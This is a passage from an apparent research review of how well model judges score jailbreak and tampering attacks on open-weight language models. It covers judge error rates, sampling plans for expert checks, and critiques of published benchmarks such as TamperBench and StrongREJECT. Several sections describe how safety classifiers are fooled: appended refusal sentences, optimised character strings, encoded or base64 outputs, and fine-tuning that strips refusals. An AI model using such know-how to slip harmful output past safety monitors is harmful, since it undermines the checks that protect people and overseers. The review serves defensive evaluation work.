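
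A judge that resists one kind of disguise may still fail on another. Gao added harmless text to replies that each judge had correctly flagged. Adding a single refusal sentence flipped 39% to 88% of the general models' verdicts but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. This fits the style experiments described earlier. But when Gao used the classifier's weights to optimise a string of characters against it, 21 of 30 verdicts flipped. Two annotators checked 80 replies whose verdicts had flipped in these tests, and all still contained the harmful content.

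### Studies that check their own judge

A researcher can avoid assuming that a judge's accuracy carries over by having people label a sample of the new attack's outputs. Several studies have done this and report good agreement between judges and people. Their figures need careful reading, but they are evidence that judges don't usually fail on unusual attacks.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) judged about 60,000 replies from 25 models by the majority verdict of three open-weight judges. Five human annotators then provided 2,100 labels for a sample of 600 replies, which covered different models, subjects and types of prompt.

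The paper reports strong agreement between the annotators and the judges, but its account of the validation gives no error rates and doesn't compare replies to requests in verse with replies to ordinary ones, although the study's main conclusion depends on that comparison. According to the introduction, people rated 5% of all outputs, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1%.

*TrojanPraise* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) is more relevant to tampering because it checked a judge on the outputs of fine-tuned models. Five annotators scored 200 pairs of requests and replies from the experiments. The paper reports that its GPT-4o judge had an accuracy of 92%, a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 14%.

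Those three figures can't all be right if they describe the same 200 pairs and the same cut-off. A judge with these error rates is right on 88% of harmless replies and 86% of harmful ones, so its overall accuracy must lie between those two numbers, whatever the mix. The judge may still be good enough for Xie and colleagues' purposes, since 86% is far above chance. But they used it to compare six kinds of fine-tuning and give only one set of error rates, so a reader can't tell whether those rates were similar across all six.

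They had also adapted the judge to their own attack. Its instructions included an example reply with an invented word that their fine-tuning had taught the models. This was a sensible way to prepare a judge for strange output, but their figures may not apply to a judge without that preparation.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past (2025)* compares a judge with two safety experts on 270 replies, but understates the judge's error rates. It reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, both calculated as shares of all 270 replies. The false positive rate should be a share of the harmless replies, and the false negative rate a share of the harmful ones. The judge wrongly flagged 10 harmless replies and missed 26 harmful ones. Given the judge's reported precision of 94.4%, about 195 of the replies must have been harmful and 75 harmless, so both true error rates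 were about 13%.

None of these studies reports whether the judge's errors changed between the conditions being compared. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak? (2026)*, a study of image-based attacks, tests this. A human annotator labelled 250 replies from four versions of an attack, including extra replies close to the judge's cut-off. The annotator and the judge agreed on 80% of the replies overall. Agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 across the four versions, where 1 is perfect.

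Using human labels instead of the judge's would have raised one version's success rate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered another's by 3.4. The judge's errors could therefore have hidden or reversed a true difference of up to about ten points between the two versions. The differences between the study's main results were large enough that their order didn't change, so a judge whose accuracy only partly transfers can still support a conclusion about a large effect.

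*On Task, Off Track (2026)* gives further evidence that a judge can be accurate across attacks. Three experts checked its judge on 300 records, 100 for each of three types of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model is processing. The judge consistently agreed with the experts on all three types. It had to decide whether the model had followed the planted instruction, which is probably easier than deciding whether a reply gives real help with something harmful.

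### Why accuracy may not carry over

A judge may have learned to recognise words that usually accompany harm instead of the harm itself. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found this fault in Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on security material, when it classified computer scripts as malicious or benign. On 74 matched pairs of ordinary scripts, Foundation-Sec was right every time, while the original Llama was right 95.3% of the time.

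Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts so that they looked different but did the same thing. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, and the original model missed none. The additional training therefore improved accuracy on familiar scripts but added a weakness that a test on them could not reveal.

The misses came from only a few kinds of rewriting. In the cases Fetterman examined most closely, evidence that the script was malicious was still present inside the model, but later processing reversed its effect on the verdict. Telling the model to judge the script's overall purpose fixed one group of misses but created others, and in one set of 43 rewritten scripts, misses rose from 5 to 12.

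A judge of harmful replies could develop the same kind of fault. If most harmful replies in its training data had numbered steps and a confident opening, it might learn to look for those features. It would then judge similar replies accurately, overrate empty ones with the same form, and miss harmful ones without it. The overrated replies that Orgad and colleagues found in damaged models fit this explanation. But Foundation-Sec reads scripts, and Fetterman chose the rewrites to expose weaknesses, so the 19 misses don't indicate how often a judge of replies would fail. Extra training also doesn't always make a classifier more fragile. In Gao's tests, the fine-tuned HarmBench classifier was far less affected by added text than the general models were.

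A judge's accuracy can also fail to carry over when two attacks produce different mixtures of subjects, even if its accuracy on each subject stays the same. *AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* includes a check of its judge on 400 replies to prompt attacks, chosen so that the judge had called about half of them successful and half unsuccessful. People read replies from both halves, so the check could find harmful replies that the judge had missed. The judge missed 33% of the harmful replies on biology but 11.4% of those on hacking.

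Suppose that 80% of one attack's harmful replies are about hacking and 20% are about biology. The judge's overall false negative rate would be about 16%. If another attack reversed those shares, the rate would be about 29%, even though the judge's accuracy on each subject stayed the same. An attack that fine-tunes a model on one subject could easily cause such a change.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless reply. Researchers often count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the replies to it. If a judge wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. Best-of-N can make that many attempts, so it can collect false positives even if the judge's error rate stays the same. After *A Coin Flip for Safety* accounted for false positives, Best-of-N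 dropped from the most successful attack to the least successful in one of the paper's comparisons.

Some tampering tests, such as Kuo and colleagues' test of 96 edits, count successes in a similar way. If the judge had a 1% false positive rate and its errors were independent, a request that none of the 96 edited models truly answered would still count as a success 62% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge that correctly marks one reply to a request as a failure is likely to do the same for similar replies. The judge's false positive rate on these edited models is also unknown.

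GCG-REINFORCE can exploit a judge's errors more directly because it uses the judge's scores to improve the attack. It may therefore find replies that the judge overrates rather than more harmful ones. The human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not rise consistently as the attacks ran longer. This is weaker evidence of overrating than it seems, because the ratings covered only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded most of the early refusals.

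### What has been tested on altered models?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* lists tampering as future work and does not test models with added defences. A few smaller studies have checked judges on altered models, but none reports a judge's error rates for each of several tampering attacks.

*RASET (2026)* tests an attack that retrains selected parts of a model. Three of its authors labelled 150 replies, 50 from each of three tampered models. Judges that gave little weight to quality, including Llama Guard 4, tended to overestimate the attack's success because they counted broken or nearly useless replies as successes. A version of the paper's own judge that accepted only replies with the highest quality rating produced no false positives but missed more harmful replies, so the main results use a slightly lower cut-off. That cut-off suits this attack, but another form of tampering might produce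 more broken text or less detailed answers, so the best cut-off for it could be different.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention (2026)*, which covers both prompt attacks and changes to models' activations, Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five errors were safe replies that it called compliant. The human labels changed the result for one kind of altered model, so agreement was not equally high everywhere. The groups that the raters compared had only 14 to 28 replies each, too few to measure how the judge's error rate differed between them.

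Wan and colleagues came closest to comparing the same judges' accuracy across attacks. Besides attacking the two Llama models with GCG, they removed each model's refusal direction and ran the same eight judges on the new replies. For the altered Llama 3, the judges' estimates of the attack's success rate ranged from 66% to 97%, so at least two judges disagreed on nearly a third of the replies. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the judges' error rates on them are unknown.

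The published figures show that the HarmBench classifier's error rates changed. On the GCG replies from Llama 3, it caught 38% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the rest. At those rates, it would have flagged at most about 38% of the altered model's replies, even if all of them were harmful, but it flagged 91%. That gap is too large for sampling error to explain, even with so few harmful GCG replies.

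The change may be an improvement. Most of the classifier's misses on the GCG replies involved misinformation, whereas the altered model probably complied with requests on every subject in the set, including many that are easier to judge. The classifier may also have flagged more harmless replies than before. People would have to label the altered model's replies to find out which happened.

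## How far can judge error distort a verdict on a safeguard?

A judge's errors can make a useless defence appear to prevent two-fifths of a model's harmful answers if the judge misses more harm in the defended model's replies than in the undefended model's. Errors at the same rate on both models are less serious, because they shrink a real difference but can't create one.

### A defence that does nothing

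In an invented example, researchers fine-tune two models on the same harmful data, one with a defence and one without. Afterwards both give harmful answers to 80% of requests, so the defence has achieved nothing. A model judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies from each model. It catches 95% of the undefended model's harmful answers but only 55% of the defended model's, perhaps because the defended model's answers still begin with an apology.

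| | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that get a harmful answer | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 95% | 55% |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 5% | 5% |
| Attack success rate the judge reports | 77% | 45% |

For every 100 requests to the undefended model, the judge flags 76 of the 80 harmful answers and 1 of the 20 harmless ones, for a total of 77. For the defended model, it flags 44 of the 80 harmful answers and 1 harmless one, for a total of 45. The researchers would report a drop of 32 percentage points, caused entirely by judge error.

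If the judge had caught only 55% of the harmful answers from both models, it would have reported 45% for both. The figures would have been far too low, but the comparison would have been right. The reason is clear from the formula for the measured rate. If h is the share of replies that are truly harmful, TPR is the true positive rate (the share of harmful replies that the judge catches) and FPR is the false positive rate, then

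measured rate = h × TPR + (1 − h) × FPR = FPR + h × (TPR − FPR)

If a judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on two models, the measured difference between the models' rates of harmful answers is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With an FPR of 5%, a true difference of 30 points would be measured as 27 points if the judge flags 95% of harmful answers, and as 15 points if it flags 55%. Apart from chance variation, the order of the models stays the same as long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

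Unequal false positives can also make a working defence look ineffective. Suppose another defence cuts truly harmful answers from 80% to 40%, because the tampered model often writes text that looks like instructions but contains nothing usable. If the judge catches 95% of this model's harmful answers but also flags 60% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 38% + 36% = 74%. The defence has halved the true rate, but the measured rate has fallen only from 77% to 74%.

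The gap in the first example, where the judge misses 5% of one model's harmful answers and 45% of the other's, is plausible. The HarmBench classifier missed 23% and 62% of harmful answers from the two untampered Llama models described earlier, though both figures came from small samples.

### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

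true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the undefended model, this gives (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 80%. For the defended model, it gives (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05), which is also 80%. But if the researchers label replies only from the undefended model and use the judge's error rates on those replies for both models, the defended model's rate becomes (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 44%. This is only one point below the uncorrected 45%, which might persuade them that the judge's errors hardly matter. Each model's result has to be corrected with error rates measured on that model's own replies.

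The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Suppose people find 100 harmful replies from the defended model and the judge caught 55 of them. Its true catch rate could be between about 45% and 64%, so the corrected success rate could be between about 67% and 99%, even if the other two numbers are exact. That range is narrow enough to show that 45% was much too low, but too wide to detect a defence that lowered the true rate from 80% to 70%.

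If a judge performs close to chance, the rate it measures is almost impossible to correct. For example, if it flags 55% of harmful replies and 45% of harmless ones, the correction formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

Researchers without labels for the defended model's replies can still calculate how badly the judge would have to perform on them for the defence to be useless. The next table shows this calculation for three possible results, assuming that 80% of replies are truly harmful with or without the defence and that the judge's false positive rate is 5%.

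| Success rate measured on the defended model | Share of harmful answers the judge would be catching if the defence were useless |
|---|---|
| 70% | 86% |
| 45% | 55% |
| 10% | 11% |

A modest change in the judge, from catching 95% of harmful answers to catching 86%, is enough to lower the measured rate from 77% to 70%. To lower it to 10%, the judge would have to miss nearly nine harmful answers in ten. That is unlikely if the replies are in ordinary English, so judge error is usually not a plausible explanation for a very large effect. It becomes plausible if the tampered model might be answering in encoded text, since two guard models flagged none of the harmful prompts they received in base64.

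### Two StrongREJECT judges on the same tampered models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues scored the same tampered models with both versions of StrongREJECT, the rubric judge and the small fine-tuned one. The table shows average scores over the harmful attacks. CRL is a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of different harmful requests close together, so that the model can't answer them in detail.

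| Model after harmful tampering | Rubric judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, undefended | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | at most 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 0.65 |

TAR refused 38% of requests, so its average could not exceed 0.62 even if every other reply had a perfect score.

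TAR scores lower on average than the undefended model under both judges. The gap is 0.35 under the fine-tuned judge and at least 0.23 under the rubric judge. Judge error could explain the whole 0.35 only if the fine-tuned judge underrated TAR's replies by 0.35 more than it underrated the undefended model's. A difference that size would be unusually large compared with the rubric judge's average error of 0.196 on harmful replies in its original validation, although that validation didn't include any replies from TAR.

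The fine-tuned judge scores the CRL model 0.06 below the undefended one, but this advantage disappears with the rubric judge, which gives both models the same score. A researcher using only one of these judges might conclude that CRL helps a little or not at all, depending on which one they used.

The fine-tuned judge gives lower scores than the rubric judge throughout. Among the six models with an exact score from both judges, the difference ranges from 0.09 to 0.15, so changing the judge can move two models by up to 0.06 relative to each other. That is enough to reverse some close rankings. For example, the CRL model scores 0.01 above Qwen3-4B-Base under the rubric judge and 0.05 below it under the fine-tuned one.

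A gap of 0.03 at one model size would mean little, but small gaps are more credible when they recur across sizes. Under the fine-tuned judge, Qwen3 models that had been trained further scored 0.03 to 0.13 lower than their base versions at all four sizes tested. Llama 3 chat models, by contrast, scored 0.03 to 0.17 higher than their base versions at all three sizes. Hossain and colleagues found largely the same patterns with the rubric judge.

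Agreement between the rubric judge and the fine-tuned judge is weak confirmation of a result. The fine-tuned judge was trained on the rubric judge's scores, so it probably overrates some of the same empty answers. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that the result depends on the judge, even when the two are closely related.

StrongREJECT agrees less closely with the three other harmfulness scores mentioned earlier, with rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.71. If the changes after tampering were roughly normally distributed, two scores with a correlation of 0.71 would disagree about 24% of the time on which of two randomly chosen combinations of model and attack changed more. At 0.54, they would disagree about 31% of the time. Many of these disagreements probably involve combinations that changed by similar amounts. Some reflect different definitions of harm, so not all of them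 are errors.

TAR's advantage also depends on whether models are compared by their average or worst score. Under the rubric judge, TAR's worst score over all attacks was only 0.12 below the undefended model's. The worst score is a better measure of protection than the average because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. The size of TAR's advantage may also be specific to the copy its developers released. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own version and ran five attacks from the original TAR paper, it scored 0.717, compared with 0.760 for the undefended model. That gap is 0.04 rather than 0.35, but the attacks differed from those in the main comparison, so the copy may not explain all of the difference.

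### Changing the judge in a vulnerability scanner

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and replies fixed and changed only the judge. They ran 25 kinds of attack on three untampered models with Garak, an open-source tool that reports a success rate for each kind, and collected about 23,000 replies. Most of Garak's judges follow simple rules, such as searching for refusal phrases. Erez and colleagues compared these judges' verdicts with those of Grok-4.1, a general model given grading instructions.

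The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies for 22 of the 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half of replies for six of them. They differed on 97% of replies for an attack called Misleading and on 1.3% for one called Continuation.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which is right, so Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the replies to the 22 unstable attacks without access to the earlier verdicts. Grok-4.1's verdicts matched these labels on 89% of the replies, and those of Garak's judges on 72%. For four of the attacks, though, Garak's simple rules matched the labels more often than Grok-4.1 did. The researchers propose replacing Garak's judge with a general model only where this raises agreement with GPT-5.2. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell to 89.3% when Grok-4.1 judged all 22 attacks.

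General models also differed from one another. GPT-4o agreed with GPT-5.2 on 85% of replies, and Microsoft's Phi-4 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 82%. For an attack called TAP, Phi-4 agreed with GPT-5.2 94% of the time and Grok-4.1 only 75%, although Grok-4.1 agreed more often overall. A majority vote of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88% of replies, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone.

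This remedy improves the labels but doesn't correct a success rate for the errors that remain. It also depends on GPT-5.2. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted ten failed attacks as successes and four successful ones as failures. Four of the ten used encoding, and on such attacks GPT-5.2 tended to count a partly decoded answer as complete. If Grok-4.1 makes the same mistake, its agreement with GPT-5.2 overstates its accuracy.

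Erez and colleagues put a margin of error around each success rate, equal to the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. Disagreement on 20% of replies, for example, gives a margin of 20 percentage points either way. They report margins of up to 33 points, but their published agreement rates imply about 40 for one attack.

These margins describe the worst case, in which every disagreement changes the success rate in the same direction. If half the disagreements went each way, the two judges' success rates would be equal. The margins don't show the direction of the disagreements, which matters most when researchers compare models.

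Erez and colleagues conclude that uncertainty depends mainly on the attack, because the margins were about equally wide across target models. If that were generally true, comparing two models under the same attack would be fairly safe. But they describe calculating the margin from one agreement rate per attack, and if that rate combines all three models, the widths would match automatically. The HarmBench classifier's results on the two Llama models suggest that the target model matters too.

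The Garak scanner's 72% is also not a fair estimate of accuracy for typical judges in tampering tests, such as StrongREJECT or a guard model, because Garak's keyword rules are much cruder.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Wan and colleagues point out that HarmBench and StrongREJECT each use a single judge to make results easier to compare. Using the same judge for every model subjects every reply to the same rule, but it doesn't ensure that the judge applies the rule equally well to every model. In the invented example, one judge scored both models and still produced a false difference of 32 points.

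Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They trace many of these conclusions to comparisons of unlike things or to measurements with low validity, meaning that they don't capture what they are supposed to. They draw on measurement theory from the social sciences, which separates a quality that can't be observed directly, such as harmfulness, from a procedure for measuring it, such as the attack success rate.

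Two studies can therefore report the same success rate but measure different things, for instance if one scores willingness and the other scores usable content. Wan and colleagues also cite evidence that success rates vary with the number of attempts, the model's settings and the prompt template.

Before a tampering test begins, researchers can arrange to send both models the same requests, allow the same number of attempts and apply the same definition of harm. But they can't ensure in advance that the judge will err equally on both models, and can only check this by having people label replies from both.

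*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) summarises Chouldechova and colleagues as concluding that the conditions for a valid comparison are rarely met. It also separates gaps in the evidence that more data would close from gaps that it wouldn't. Unequal judge error is the second kind, so testing more requests won't help either.

### Claims about how long a safeguard lasts

Some claims about durability have changed for reasons that have little to do with judges. An early version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported resistance to attacks with up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The abstract of the published version claims only that attackers can't remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps". According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, researchers often report that their defences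 resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result in tests by other teams is several hundred. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues on the durability of open-weight safeguards as an example of how unreliable evaluation has led to disputed and overturned conclusions.

*TamperBench* changed its verdict on CRL between versions. An earlier version named CRL, then called Triplet, as a leading defence because its average score under harmful attacks was 0.25 below the undefended model's. That version used 64 harmful examples for ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and only 2% of the training data was harmful in the attacks that add a fixed framing. The current version uses 1,350 harmful examples and no harmless ones in those attacks, and CRL's advantage has fallen to 0.06 or nothing, depending on the judge. Stronger attacks most likely explain the drop,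 though Hossain and colleagues made other changes too. The earlier version's worst-case result, which put CRL only 0.01 below the undefended model under the most effective attack, has held up better.

A judge that misses harmful answers can still make a safeguard seem to last longer than it does. Suppose researchers keep fine-tuning a defended model and declare its safeguard broken when the measured success rate reaches 50%. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the measured rate reaches 50% when half of the replies are harmful. If it catches only 55% of this model's harmful answers, with the same rate of false flags, the measured rate doesn't reach 50% until 90% of the replies are harmful. With a cut-off of 60%, the safeguard would never appear to break, because the measured rate would be only 55% even if every reply were harmful.

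## How can a judge be checked on a new attack, and what should experts read?

To check a judge on a new attack, researchers need qualified people to label a random sample of that attack's outputs, including some that the judge called safe. Most of the reading goes into the outputs called safe, because harmful ones are usually rare among them. An expert could read 60 without finding a harmful one, and the judge might still have missed dozens.

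### A check, step by step

Once the judge has given its verdicts on the tampered models' outputs, researchers first group the outputs by attack, target model and form of text, since the judge's error rates can change with each. A defended model and its undefended counterpart go into separate groups, because a difference in how many errors the judge makes on each can create a false difference between them. A simple program can sort the outputs by form, separating ordinary English from other languages, strings that look encoded, heavy repetition and blank replies.

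Outputs without a readable verdict need their own group. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight model judges, counts how these failures are handled as part of a judge's reliability. It records whether a program could read the judge's answer and what the program did if it couldn't. A program that enters "safe" by default creates false negatives even if the judge understood the text.

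Researchers draw two random samples from each group, one of outputs the judge flagged and one of outputs it did not. If the judge flags one output in ten, a single random sample of 100 would contain only about ten flagged outputs, too few to estimate the judge's precision.

The researchers then mix the two samples and remove the judge's verdicts so that readers can't follow them. Readers also shouldn't know which model wrote an output or whether that model had a defence. Readers record separately whether the model tried to comply and whether the output contains usable help, and can answer "can't tell" to either question. A chemist should read the chemistry answers, while trained labellers without a science degree can read most of the harassment outputs.

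McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological ability. When people grade the answers, it asks developers to report the graders' qualifications, whether they worked blind, how many graded each answer, how they settled disagreements and how closely they agreed.

The last step is to calculate error rates for each group, with intervals. Here are invented results for a group of 1,000 outputs.

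| | Flagged | Called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the group | 100 | 900 |
| Outputs that experts read | 40 | 60 |
| Outputs that experts found harmful | 32 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful outputs in the group | 80 | 45 |

The estimates scale each sample up to the full number of outputs. The judge caught about 80 harmful outputs and missed about 45, so its false negative rate is 45 out of 125, or 36%. Dividing the 3 misses by the 35 harmful outputs the experts found would give 9%, which is far too low because the experts read a much larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones.

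The 36% estimate is still very uncertain. Three harmful outputs in 60 are compatible with a true share of 1% to 14%, or 9 to 125 misses in the group. Even if the judge caught exactly 80, its false negative rate could be between 10% and 61%. Researchers who correct a success rate for judge error have to include this uncertainty in the corrected rate.

### What if experts find nothing?

Reading flagged outputs can't reveal a judge's blind spot, because the blind spot consists of harmful outputs that the judge doesn't flag. If the researchers had read only the 100 flagged outputs, they would have known that the judge's precision was 80%, but they would have had the same 100 labels whether the judge had missed no harmful outputs or 500.

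Suppose an expert reads 60 of the 900 judge-negatives and finds none harmful. If a share *p* of the judge-negatives were harmful, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound is 4.9%, or up to about 44 misses among the 900 outputs.

Whether that is good enough depends on the claim. With 80 harmful outputs among those flagged, the true attack success rate is between 8% and about 12%, which is precise enough for many purposes. But the judge could still have missed as many as 44 of 124 harmful outputs, a false negative rate of 35%.

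The next table shows how the bound shrinks if experts read more judge-negatives and still find none harmful. The last column gives the time for six attacks, with 900 judge-negatives each and two readers per output. It assumes eight minutes per reading, a figure from an invented sample report in STREAM.

| Judge-negatives read per attack | Upper bound on harmful share | Possible misses per attack | Highest false negative rate | Expert hours for six attacks |
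|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 44 | 35% | 96 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 18 | 18% | 240 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9 | 10% | 480 |

Reading 40 flagged outputs per attack as well as 60 judge-negatives would add 64 hours, bringing the total for one model to 160 hours. Comparing a defended model with an undefended one would take 320 hours and cost $32,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is more than twelve times what Souly and colleagues spent on labels for StrongREJECT.

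Pooling the attacks saves less expert reading than it seems to. If experts find nothing harmful in 360 judge-negatives from six attacks, the upper bound on the harmful share of the pool is 0.8%, or about 45 of 5,400 outputs. All 45 could come from the same attack, as researchers would expect if only one attack produced encoded text. Setting a separate bound for each attack gives six chances to be wrong, so to be 95% confident in all six at once, researchers would have to raise each bound from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

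Researchers can save time by reading in stages. If five of the first 20 outputs the judge marked harmless from an attack are actually harmful, the judge has a serious fault, and fixing it makes more sense than measuring it precisely. Researchers might decode the text before the judge grades it, or change the grading prompt. They would then need to test the repaired judge on a fresh sample, because the repair may work only on the outputs that prompted it.

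### Which outputs should experts read?

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of the outputs a judge marked negative has a 45% chance of appearing in a random sample of 60. Researchers can add outputs that the judge seems more likely to have mislabeled, but each way of choosing them misses some kinds of error.

| Outputs chosen for reading | Blind spot this can catch | What it misses |
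|---|---|---|
| Random judge-negatives | Any kind, if common enough | Rare faults |
| Outputs on which judges disagree | A weakness of one judge | Errors that the judges share |
| Outputs with a low-confidence verdict | Borderline content | Confident errors |
| Unusual text | Encoded, garbled or foreign-language text | Fluent euphemism, stories and split answers |
| Groups whose verdicts don't fit an ability test | A group of capable answers scored as useless | Faults that affect few outputs |

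Disagreement between judges is a popular way to choose which replies people review because it needs only a second judge. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as literary and scholarly tasks and had three open-weight judges label each reply safe or unsafe by majority vote. Human reviewers saw only replies that lacked a two-to-one majority or were marked as uncertain. Three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority unless one fails to answer. Judges often make the same mistakes, and no reviewer would see a reply that all three confidently misjudged.

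Erez and colleagues used disagreement between their first two judges to choose whole attacks for checking. They did not check the three kinds of attack on which the judges mostly agreed, although two judges can agree and both be wrong. The filter also saved little work because it selected nearly every attack. Disagreement may be more informative if the judges receive different versions of the text, such as the raw reply and a decoded one.

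Checking a guard model's confidence takes almost no extra work, since its scores for "safe" and "unsafe" are already available. Low confidence helps with borderline replies, but a judge that can't read a cipher may label the text harmless with high confidence. The wrong labels in Maddula's audit also came with high confidence.

Researchers can find unusual text without relying on the judge. They can measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Ciphers and word salad tend to have high perplexity and endless repetition has very low perplexity, so both extremes are worth checking. A language detector would pick out French replies to English requests, which could result from a *TamperBench* attack that trains on French. Researchers can also run common decoders on any remaining strings. None of these checks would catch the sourdough recipe disguised as advice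 on dog care, because it is fluent English.

An ability test can cast doubt on a whole group of verdicts. If a tampered model still answers difficult biology questions correctly but the judge scores nearly all its harmful biology answers as empty, experts should read some of those answers. But the mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Before tampering, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on several biology tests but scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them.

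The ability test also has to be hard enough to detect differences. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate models. The answer format can also affect whether a test detects a difference. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when each question had one correct option. When the models had to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

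Outputs chosen because they look suspicious need to be counted separately from the rest. Suppose a judge labels 900 outputs harmless, and 50 of them contain unusual text. Experts read all 50 and find 20 harmful, then read 60 of the other 850 and find none. Scaling each set separately gives an estimate of 20 misses, or 2.2% of the 900. The upper bound is about 61, because finding no harmful outputs among those 60 is still consistent with up to 41 misses among the 850. Treating all 110 readings as one random sample would suggest about 164 misses, or 18%.

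It makes sense for experts to read a random sample from every group and spend any remaining time on unusual text and mismatches. Only the random sample can reveal a fault nobody thought to look for.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can also test a judge by altering outputs whose correct labels they already know. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library, built at RAND, that automates this. A model rewrites each reply, a second model checks the result, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. The library then compares the judge's verdict with the expected one.

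Some of the changes should not affect the verdict. The library adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrases the reply, and makes it longer or shorter. It also submits identical copies to see whether the verdict is stable. A "label flip" keeps the topic and structure but alters the content so that the correct verdict changes. To test a judge of tampered models this way, an evaluator could remove the working details from a harmful answer, keep its headings and numbered steps, and see whether the judge still flags it.

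Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows their average accuracy on the safety benchmarks HarmBench and FORTRESS. FORTRESS covers risks to national security and public safety.

| Change to the reply | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Layout only (three versions) | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
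| Label flip | 63% | 50% |
| Identical copies | 68% | 83% |

The paper calls the judges robust on both benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. But low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the changes affected the judges. A judge that disagreed with the original label and never changed its verdict would fail every test that leaves the meaning intact. To measure the effect of a change, researchers need to compare verdicts on the original and altered replies, as Zhou and colleagues did with their nine additions.

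The samples were also very small. Dev and colleagues report choosing ten replies from each of these benchmarks, but most of the HarmBench scores are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that they used 15 replies there. A judge that gets 10 of 15 replies right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 38% to 88%. These results show what the library can do but are too imprecise to rank judges.

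Its tests of AI agents show why people need to review the altered text. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of 16 transcripts that GPT-4o had edited to add harmful behaviour, mainly because its safeguards interfered with the editing. On the finished transcripts, the best group of three judges was right 90.6% of the time, no better than the best single judges.

To check a judge on a new tampering attack, researchers could take outputs that experts have labelled harmful and encode them, split them up or replace key terms with code words. Running the judge on the altered outputs would show which changes it can handle, and would require far fewer expert readings than a search for rare misses. But this tests only changes that somebody thought of, so it can't replace a random sample of what the tampered models wrote.

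### Expert checks in published evaluations

The most thorough published tampering evaluation by a developer used human experts mainly as a baseline for the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release to stop it from refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other models and human experts.

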